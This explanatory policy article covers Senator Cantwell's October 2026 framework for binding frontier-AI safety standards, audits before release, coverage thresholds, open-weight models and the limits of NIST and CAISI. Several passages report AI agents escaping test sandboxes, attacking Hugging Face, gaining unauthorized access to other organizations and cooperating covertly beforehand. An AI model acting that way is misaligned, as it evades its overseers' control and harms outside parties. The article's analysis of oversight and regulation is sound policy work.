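# Senator Cantwell's October 2026 proposal for mandatory safety standards for frontier AI

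## What did Senator Cantwell propose in October 2026?

On 7 October 2026, Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the United States Senate's Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, currently make them. Under Cantwell's central demand, federal experts would write legally binding safety standards, and no developer could release a covered model (one to which the standards apply) until an independent audit had confirmed that it meets them. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee press release that introduced the framework, lists both requirements near the top.

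The framework is not legally binding. It has no legislative text, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted the same day, so the Senate has no bill to vote on and there is no statutory definition of the models it would cover. An anonymous Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that the principles could grow into more than one bill and that the intention was bipartisan legislation. Cantwell also meant them to guide executive action, which needs no vote in Congress. The principles are her own position, not that of the committee, which has a Republican majority.

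### The six principles

In the order of the release, they are:

1. Enforceable federal safety standards: NIST, the government's standards agency, would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would update them regularly.
2. Continuous testing, review and auditing: the government and outside experts would keep testing the models, and independent auditors would confirm that they comply.
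3. Transparency and accountability: developers would publish the potential risks of their models and what they do about them, report safety incidents to the government, and face consequences for violations.
4. Public-private partnerships: government and industry would work together on AI that defends against AI-powered cyberattacks, and Washington would help states and localities protect critical infrastructure.
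5. Protections for children, workers and people subject to AI decisions: this covers children's use of AI products, money for worker training, and human oversight where AI has a part in consequential decisions.
6. Global cooperation: the United States would lead other countries in adopting common AI safety and security standards.

The first principle cannot work without the second and third. The Senate Commerce Committee release lists five points under the standards heading: NIST should write the standards, they must address a list of catastrophic risks, safeguards should be proportionate, open-source models need specialized standards, and the government should keep the standards up to date. None specifies an auditor or a penalty, although the heading includes the word "enforceable".

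Testing and auditing help show whether a model meets a standard. Suppose a standard required a model to refuse to help design a pathogen, even when a skilled user tries to trick it. Someone would have to try to trick the model to find out whether it complies, and a company trying to meet a launch date is a poor choice for the job. Auditors also need specific requirements to check, which is presumably why Cantwell wants the standards to be "measurable". If a standard only required models to be reasonably safe, each auditor would have to invent the test.

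Disclosure matters because a test before release covers only what the testers thought to try. If a model misbehaves later, or inside the developer's own offices, the government would normally learn of it from the developer, which has reasons to keep quiet. The most specific demand in Cantwell's press release is that covered models "should not be released" without an audit. Making that a prohibition would require someone with the power to stop a release or punish it afterwards, and Cantwell has not yet chosen who that would be. The aide told Roll Call that enforcement was a matter for the talks that would turn the principles into legislation, and mentioned civil or criminal penalties as possibilities.

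### Standards, audits and preemption

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops ways to measure things and publishes technical standards on subjects ranging from weights to encryption. It is not a regulator, so it does not license AI models or fine the companies that make them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. Like Cantwell, OpenAI looks to this part of the government. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published four months before her framework, the company urged Washington to strengthen CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

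A technical standard is a specification, such as a way to run a test or a threshold that a product should reach, and following it is voluntary by default. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under powers it has from Congress, and breaking it has legal consequences. A law or regulation can make a standard compulsory, much as a city turns a model building code into law by adopting it. Later in October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these practices are voluntary. Under Cantwell's first principle, NIST would still write the standards, but they would become compulsory, which would require Congress to pass a statute.

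An audit is generally a check of compliance by a body that the developer does not control. Unlike in a test, the auditor compares several kinds of evidence (test results, security arrangements, internal records) with a set of requirements and gives a verdict. Existing outside assessments of AI models fall some way short of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best lack features that are normal in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on a company's non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system within a fixed period to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. It also argues for assessing the whole organization and not just one system. Cantwell's condition for release could refer to almost any point on that scale, and a short look at one finished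 model is a very different burden from standing access to a company's files.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more than the federal minimum, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. Preemption matters here because several states already have AI laws, and because Cantwell campaigned in 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. According to a chronology in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*, she held a roundtable on the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and the attorneys general of both their states. By late June, by Cantwell's account, the text withheld $42 billion in broadband money unless states agreed to stop making and enforcing AI laws. This condition was not strictly preemption, because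 states could refuse the money, but few could have done so comfortably.

None of the six headings in the 2026 framework mentions state law. But shortly before the framework's release, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said a federal standard would need to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", Roll Call reported.

### What a ranking member can do

As ranking member, Cantwell is the senior member of the minority party on her committee. She can introduce bills, as any senator can, and she can question witnesses, offer amendments, direct the minority's staff and publish documents such as this one. She has also written letters. She and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science adviser to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-driven cyber threats, according to the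 Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. She cannot schedule a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full Senate, because the chair decides when to hold one.

When Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, it passed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which she led with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and five others, but the bill never became law. The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* records that the bill would have authorized the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. She and three of her earlier co-sponsors have since reintroduced it with CAISI in place of the institute. Its standards are voluntary, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.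 The October framework therefore goes well beyond the bill she had already backed in the same Congress. Roll Call suggested that the framework could set the tone for her return as chair if Democrats won the Senate in the November midterm elections.

### Why she acted then

The framework followed ten weeks of public statements on the same theme. On 30 July 2026, a Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cantwell argued at the hearing that the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* lists the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security as the testers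 she had in mind. Such expertise matters because testers can't judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear trigger unless they know how such triggers work, and people who know that mostly work for governments or under secrecy rules.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), Cantwell also argued against a "self-certification model", under which companies vouch for their own products. She said that some people were proposing this model and that it "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation". She probably had in mind the Boeing 737 MAX, which is built in her state. Federal regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying it, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, agreed that a voluntary regime did not match the scale of the problem.

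Ramzanali agreed with nearly everything Cantwell put to him, so the exchange is better evidence of what she thinks than of whether she is right. Testing shows what a model can do, but a biological attack also requires laboratory services and access to dangerous agents, and Ramzanali wanted the government to examine every part of that chain. He called the international side the hardest because countries' interests diverge. Cantwell replied that the regimes against nuclear proliferation deserved study as a precedent, an idea that led to her sixth principle.

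At the July hearing, Cantwell spoke of federal experts and did not mention audits. In her October framework, outside experts test alongside the government, and an independent audit is the condition for release. The aide told Roll Call that, for example, nuclear and biological weapons might call for national security expertise, while a third-party tester might be well placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

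By mid-September she was using stronger language. Schlosser (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*, reported her warning about groups of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) acting together. She also complained that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing. The basic idea was in print by 2023, three years earlier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed a minimum set of safety standards for frontier developers that included thorough risk assessments, informed by tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent scrutiny by external experts. Congress has not made either compulsory since. Her complaint is fair, but it leaves out that she chaired the committee for more than a year of that period and that the bill she moved through it did not make testing a condition of release.

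Events in September gave her further reason to publish. AI companies disclosed new cases of agents breaching outside systems, and on September 29 their executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Binding rules made no progress, as Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to Trump's opposition to regulation. Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cantwell was not part of those negotiations and could not call a markup, so she had few better ways to influence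 the bill than to publish the terms she wanted in it.

Cantwell released the plan four weeks before the midterms. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) observed that the states, the companies and the White House were pursuing separate, uncoordinated efforts at the time. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) described the release as a bet on a fast-changing landscape, growing public anxiety and calls from parts of the industry for government action.

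## Which AI systems and which dangers would the standards cover?

In the first of the five points under her standards heading, Cantwell asks NIST for what the Senate Commerce Committee release calls "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Risk-based means that models capable of more harm face stricter requirements. Measurable means, roughly, that two competent testers who examine the same model should reach the same verdict. The heading refers to development as well as deployment, which matters because several of the dangers on Cantwell's list can arise before a model has any customers.

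Cantwell has not set a numerical threshold for "catastrophic", but state lawmakers have. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets it at more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as Brookings explains in *What is California's AI safety law*. New York and Illinois adopted similar figures, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, also uses similar figures, but it counts serious injuries along with deaths and requires the harm to come from a single incident.

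These thresholds are high. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face that same month, nobody died and the damage was probably well under a billion dollars. Under California's figures, the breach would matter mainly as a warning of something worse. The FRONTIER Act covers such warnings in a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control however little harm results, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. NIST would probably need a similar category, or its standards would have little to do with the events that prompted them.

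### The dangers on the list

AI-enabled cyberattacks are the danger with the most public evidence. They include a criminal asking a model to find weak points in a hospital's software and an AI agent carrying out a whole intrusion alone. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, that episode pushed the White House to consider government review of models before release, for the first time under this administration. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found flaws in some of the encryption that secures online communications (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*). Defenders want these abilities too, because flaws have to be found before they can be repaired. A standard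 that simply banned the abilities would therefore also hurt defenders.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the question is how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already learn from textbooks and search engines, so the FRONTIER Act counts only "assistance not otherwise publicly available". Someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which no chatbot can supply, while for a pathogen, knowledge and laboratory skill are a larger part of the obstacle. Evidence has to come from evaluations, because waiting for a real incident would mean waiting for a catastrophe, but the most informative results are often too sensitive to publish.

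Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not ask for and that they cannot correct or stop it. A small example occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents communicated and cooperated covertly before the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). This is far from humanity losing control of AI, but it is the same kind of failure.

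Cantwell puts the last two dangers in one phrase, "automated improvement and autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments". Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computer system designed to let nothing reach the outside world. The OpenAI agent escaped from one. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also left test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. These escapes began inside the companies, where a ban on unaudited releases would not have applied. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders for scrutiny of models before both internal and external deployment. Cantwell's reference to development leaves room for scrutiny before internal deployment, but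 her one firm prohibition concerns release.

Automated improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI. The incident reports Cantwell wants would include "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which Roll Call explained as a model developing itself or other models without human instruction. The best public evidence on this danger is a company's promise rather than an accident. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Reece (2026), who quotes the pledge in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even this short delay would limit the recursive part of the process. The pledge would be pointless if a new model could not help develop the next one, so it is fair evidence that recursive self-improvement is already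 a practical concern.

Cantwell's third point calls for proportionate safeguards, with "heightened review and oversight" for systems that exhibit dangerous capabilities and for those capable of self-improvement that may bypass safety controls. The scope of the second category depends heavily on how "may" is interpreted. If it covers any model that helps engineers build its successor, most frontier models would fall into the stricter tier, and the tier would do little to distinguish among them. If it requires evidence that a model has tried to get around its controls, the stricter review might begin only after the first serious incident.

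### From a danger to a standard

Cyberattacks are the easiest danger to set a measurable standard for. The example below uses invented figures, but NIST would have to settle each matter it covers.

1. Capability threshold: the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used, fully updated software without human help.
2. Test: evaluators give the model good tools, a fixed budget and 50 isolated systems with flaws that are not public. If it breaks into five or more, it has crossed the threshold.
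3. Required safeguard: above the threshold, the developer offers the full capability only to vetted security professionals, makes the public version refuse such work, and protects the model against theft.
4. Pass or fail: independent testers make 300 separate attempts to get the public version to carry out an attack task. It passes if every attempt fails.

The pass mark is weaker than it looks. If 300 independent attempts all fail, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At a rate of exactly 1 percent, an attacker who tried a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once. NIST could demand more attempts or require the developer to block users who keep trying, but either would cost money and inconvenience honest customers. How much risk to leave is a political choice, even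 when it is made in a technical document.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, extends this approach to several levels of danger. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would be modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels, under which a laboratory that handles a deadly virus needs far more protection than one that handles a harmless bacterium. Cantwell's "proportionate safeguards" could well mean a similar system. The comparison is imperfect because a known pathogen stays much the same from year to year, while an AI model can become more dangerous after its test if users connect it to better tools or find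 better ways to instruct it.

Biological threats fit the four steps less well. Evaluators can't let a model help make a pathogen to see whether the pathogen works, so they must use substitutes, such as questions on laboratory problems or harmless experiments that need similar skills. These tests produce a score, but people can reasonably disagree about how much real danger a given score represents.

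Loss of control is harder to test with this procedure. A cyber test measures what a model can do when it tries, but a test for loss of control has to show what the model will do when it thinks nobody is checking, and a capable model may recognize the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that avoiding loss of control depends on careful training, on how well developers can see what is happening inside the model, and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Much of that depends on how the developer behaves. Automated improvement is harder still to test model by model, because its speed depends on the company's computing power and staff as well as on the model. Whether an agent escapes also depends on how well its sandbox is built.

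For these dangers, NIST could set requirements for the developer instead. It might specify how to isolate a test environment, who must approve the internal use of a new model, or how long the company must study it first. Americans for Responsible Innovation favors a version of this. Under its blueprint, the federal government would hold each covered developer's safety framework (its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks) to minimum standards, according to Rocco in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, but the procedures themselves may be poor, so the value of such rules depends on the evidence that the procedures prevent accidents.

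### Which models would be covered?

Cantwell's release ban applies to "covered models", which she does not define. She comes closest when she refers to systems that could cause catastrophic harm. That is hard to use as a legal test because nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has examined it, and a developer needs to know before training starts whether it must budget for an audit. Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly avoided this problem by counting things that are easier to observe.

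The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American bills generally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that total. Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it in advance and because more compute generally produces a more capable model. But that relationship changes as engineers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

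Money is the other common measure. A revenue threshold spares small companies and university laboratories, but it can miss a laboratory with rich investors that trains a very capable model before selling anything. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, measured a developer's size by revenue alone. The FRONTIER Act considers spending as well as revenue. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants classify it.

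Three invented developers show how much the choice matters. Alder sells a popular AI assistant. It used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its newest model, earned $20 billion last year and has spent $30 billion on AI in three years. Birch is a research laboratory funded by investors. Its model, which is as capable as Alder's, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and about $300 million of computing in the past year. Birch earned $10 million and has spent $4 billion on AI in three years. Cedar is a twelve-person company with $10 million in annual revenue. It spent $3 million and used 2 × 10²⁴ operations on a specialized biology model that is very good at tasks that would help someone make a pathogen.

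| Law or proposal | What triggers the main duties | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Massachusetts S. 2630 (a bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue of at least $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of compute for the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (a bill) | More than $5 million of compute for the model and more than $100 million for all models in 12 months | Yes | Yes | No |
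| EU AI Act, strictest tier | At least 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Yes | Yes | Only if designated |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, over 36 months | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, over 36 months | Yes | No | No |
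| A pure capability test | Dangerous results in an evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it |

Alder is covered every time. Birch's model is just as dangerous, but the revenue tests exempt Birch from the main duties in the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, Birch would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. It would not need an annual audit, because that applies only to the large tier, which has both a spending and a revenue threshold. If Congress used that tier to decide who needs an audit before release, Birch could release its model without one.

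Cedar falls below every numerical threshold. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one reason he gave was that rules focused on the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The European Union lets its AI Office designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. That works if officials hear about Cedar in time, but a company of twelve people may not attract much attention.

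Even the compute threshold is hard to apply. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. None of the three is from Anthropic, whose Mythos model had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Mythos may have used less compute than the threshold, but more likely outsiders can't estimate a model's compute well when the company doesn't publish the details. Either way, a regulator would need the right to demand the figure from the company.

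Cantwell's fifth point, regular updating, would help here if it covered the thresholds as well as the standards, but she doesn't say whether it would. The official who would administer the FRONTIER Act could raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which would free some developers from its duties. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper to produce, the official would need to lower the thresholds, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no power to do so.

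A capability test comes closest to what Cantwell seems to want, and it has some corporate support. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release of "frontier-defining" models, whose abilities may be new and whose risks are less well understood. The danger is that such a test gives officials discretion, and developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. The Trump administration has not published its existing framework for reviewing frontier models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers, as Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

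The best arrangement is probably a mixture. Developers above a set level of compute or spending would have to submit their models for evaluation, whatever their revenue, and the results would determine which safeguards and audits follow. Officials could also add a case like Cedar by name, if they published their reasons. This would require more testing than any of the American bills, including tests of many models that turn out to be harmless.

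### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps them on its own servers can repair the model, cut off a user or withdraw the product. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and no government order will retrieve the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, usually for far less than the original training cost.

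Cantwell's fourth point therefore calls for specialized standards. She uses the term "open-source", which the Open Source Initiative defines by the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, but some developers publish weights under narrower licenses. The distinction hardly matters for catastrophic misuse, because the danger comes from the copy of the model on someone else's computer. The Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs calls for more open American models.

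In the invented cyber standard above, Alder could pass by restricting its full model to vetted professionals and making the public version refuse dangerous requests. Neither safeguard would work if Alder published the model's weights. Evaluators would have to test an open-weight model with its refusals removed and judge whether it was safe for anyone to have. The audit before release would also matter much more, because later testing might reveal a problem that nobody could fix. Updated standards would apply to the next model but not to existing copies.

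Supporters of open development reasonably object that a developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to pay for an audit and cannot supervise strangers who modify its work. A standard that assumed such supervision would amount to a ban. A ban would also end the benefits of openness, which lets researchers inspect a model and lets businesses run it without depending on one of a few large companies. Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), so burdens on American developers might send users to Chinese models. Western companies are trying to compete, and several released open models in the week before Cantwell published her framework, according to Capelouto's *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (2026).

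Open-source developers also have reason to worry about who writes the rules. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House showed its unpublished review framework to large companies and largely left open-source developers out.

Supporters can reply that the standards need not cover most open models. If the stricter rules applied only above a measured level of dangerous capability, they would not reach a university's language model or a small company's translation tool. The government could pay to evaluate models that earn no money. It could also offer a safe harbor, which would legally protect developers who meet published conditions. The Manhattan Institute wants one for open weights. This fits Cantwell's own text, in which she asks for both protection against misuse and "clear guidance" that would speed up American leadership in open-source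 AI.

That answers the complaint about cost better than the one about China. If a Chinese laboratory has already published an equally dangerous model, stopping an American company from publishing its own protects few people, and the company loses customers. The case for strict rules is strongest when the American model would be the first of its kind that anyone could download. NIST would therefore have to compare each open model with those already available, and repeat the comparison whenever a foreign laboratory published a better one.

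## Who would write the standards, and could NIST do it?

Keeping such comparisons current would take permanent staff with access to American and foreign models. Cantwell gives the job to NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee release calls for standards "developed by federal experts at NIST in coordination with other relevant federal agencies". It doesn't name the other agencies, but obvious candidates are the intelligence agencies, the health agencies and the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. Cantwell leaves open who decides when the agencies disagree, which they probably will. For example, NIST normally publishes its test methods, but an intelligence agency may want to keep the methods for testing whether a model can help with bioweapons inside government.

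### How a NIST standard becomes binding

NIST is not a regulator, so someone else has to make its standards binding. States write NIST's handbook on scales and fuel pumps into their laws. The Pentagon puts NIST's cybersecurity requirements into contracts with suppliers. The Secretary of Commerce approves NIST's encryption standards, which federal agencies must then use.

Contracts are the easiest of these methods to extend to AI, because the government can change its purchasing terms without a new law. But they reach only companies that want federal business, so a developer could give up its government sales and release an unaudited model anyway. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of getting developers to protect their models against theft and misuse. It rated federal purchasing conditions medium on both security and likely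 compliance. It rated a statutory regime high on both, but with the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are judgments based on seven existing security regimes and interviews. To cover developers that forgo federal business, Cantwell needs a statute, which Congress could write in several ways.

Congress could write the standards into the statute by reference, forbidding the release of any covered model that didn't meet the requirements of a named NIST document. NIST's experts would control the text, and the rule would take effect quickly if the document already existed, but it doesn't. If the law names one edition, Congress must pass another law each time the tests improve. If it names the document "as amended", NIST changes the law whenever it changes the document. A company barred from releasing a model could then argue in court that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power without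 adequate limits, or that NIST had skipped the public comment that binding rules normally require. Courts have usually allowed broad delegations to agencies, so the procedural complaint is probably the more serious one, and Congress could address it by prescribing a procedure.

Congress could also refer to a standard that NIST did not write. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the private body that coordinates American standards work. In June 2026 a committee accredited by ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a standard for frontier AI risks, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Using that standard would save NIST some work, but an agency would still have to review and adopt it, and courts are warier of private groups making law than of agencies doing so.

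Another route is rulemaking by the Commerce Secretary. NIST would draft the standards, and the Secretary would propose them as a rule, take public comments, answer the important ones and issue a final version. A precedent is a 1967 law that let the Secretary set mandatory flammability standards for fabrics, with research from NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. In 1971 the department issued one for children's sleepwear. The FRONTIER Act would use a similar process. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to write three rules, each within 180 days (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). One would set minimum requirements for company safety frameworks.

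That timetable is ambitious, because major federal rules often take more than a year. The longer process does give a rule some legal protection. Judges can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important evidence, and a public record of comments and answers helps show that it didn't. That record can't make up for a vague statute, though. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress left "catastrophic" undefined, a court would eventually decide what it meant.

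The last option is for NIST to write the technical content and a separate agency to adopt and enforce it. Flammability standards ended up this way in 1973, when the new Consumer Product Safety Commission took them over. The statutory regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch also separates the two jobs. A new institute within the Commerce Department would run the regime, with NIST's standards as an input. Separation would protect NIST's relations with developers, who currently work with CAISI by choice and might show less to an agency that could fine them. But a new agency takes time to staff, and its lawyers would have to defend standards that NIST wrote. The White House told Congress in March 2026 not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

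Rulemaking by the Secretary, with NIST drafting the standards, looks like the best of these options. It uses an existing department, leaves the technical work to technical staff, and makes the standards easier to defend in court than a document NIST could amend by itself.

### Cantwell's change of position

In February 2026 Cantwell was asking for much less than she did in October. Young sponsored S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and Cantwell, Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, co-sponsored it. The bill would require NIST's director to establish CAISI within 90 days of enactment. CAISI already exists, but the executive branch set it up, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress.

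Under the bill, nearly all of CAISI's work would be voluntary for companies. Its mission would be to help the private sector and government agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI. It would work from public information and whatever companies chose to provide. It would contribute to consensus standards for testing the parts of an AI system, including the training data, the computing infrastructure and the trained model. NIST's director would consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least once a quarter.

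The part most relevant to catastrophic risk is a joint program with the Energy Department. NIST could use the national laboratories, including their classified facilities, to test models for autonomous cyberattack abilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. The program would end after seven years. Under a separate clause, the section on CAISI gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

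The 2024 forerunner, which never became law, took the same voluntary approach. The Senate referred S. 3952 to the Commerce Committee the day Young introduced it, and Cruz decides whether it gets a markup. A comparable House bill has moved further. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved California Republican Jay Obernolte's measure to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

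By October Cantwell wanted compulsory standards and an audit before release. Roll Call called the framework an "evolution" of her earlier work and linked it to the sharp rise in safety concerns over the preceding months. That explanation is plausible, because the breach at Hugging Face and the later disclosures all came between the bill and the framework. Her change also fits a wider argument about voluntary rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (September 2026) warns that treating such rules as permanent could produce a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability.

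Some of S. 3952 would still be useful under the October framework, especially the classified testing and a section that expands NIST's authority to hire technical experts. Other parts would conflict with it. The bill allows only the company and CAISI to see a company's confidential material, but an agency deciding whether to block a release, or defending that decision in court, would have to see it too. CAISI also couldn't enforce a standard, or even test every covered model, if it depended on what developers chose to provide.

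### What CAISI has to work with

The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November that calls the center tiny. If each expert costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, which is modest for this field, $10 million pays for forty people and leaves nothing for computing.

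Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. He called that "insufficient" and offered amendments to authorize $100 million and to end the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, Roll Call reported. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Obernolte's figures were also for a center that evaluates and advises. A center that drafts binding rules and keeps them current under threat of lawsuits would presumably cost more.

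CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. An acting head can sign documents, but a rule that sets how much risk the public should bear needs a leader who will stay long enough to defend it.

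In 2025, according to NIST, CAISI evaluated several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI found that agents built on the most secure of those models were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. A standard needs measured comparisons like this one. But CAISI later stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why, ABC News reported. Outsiders can't tell how many frontier models CAISI has tested since, or how well it tested them.

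Safety regulation has not been CAISI's main assignment either. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI: the adoption of AI at home, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The last two overlap with Cantwell's list, but none of the five involves deciding how safe a model must be before release. According to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, CAISI also has seventeen tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan, and in December 2025 it was looking for employees, guest researchers, and nonprofit partners to carry them out.

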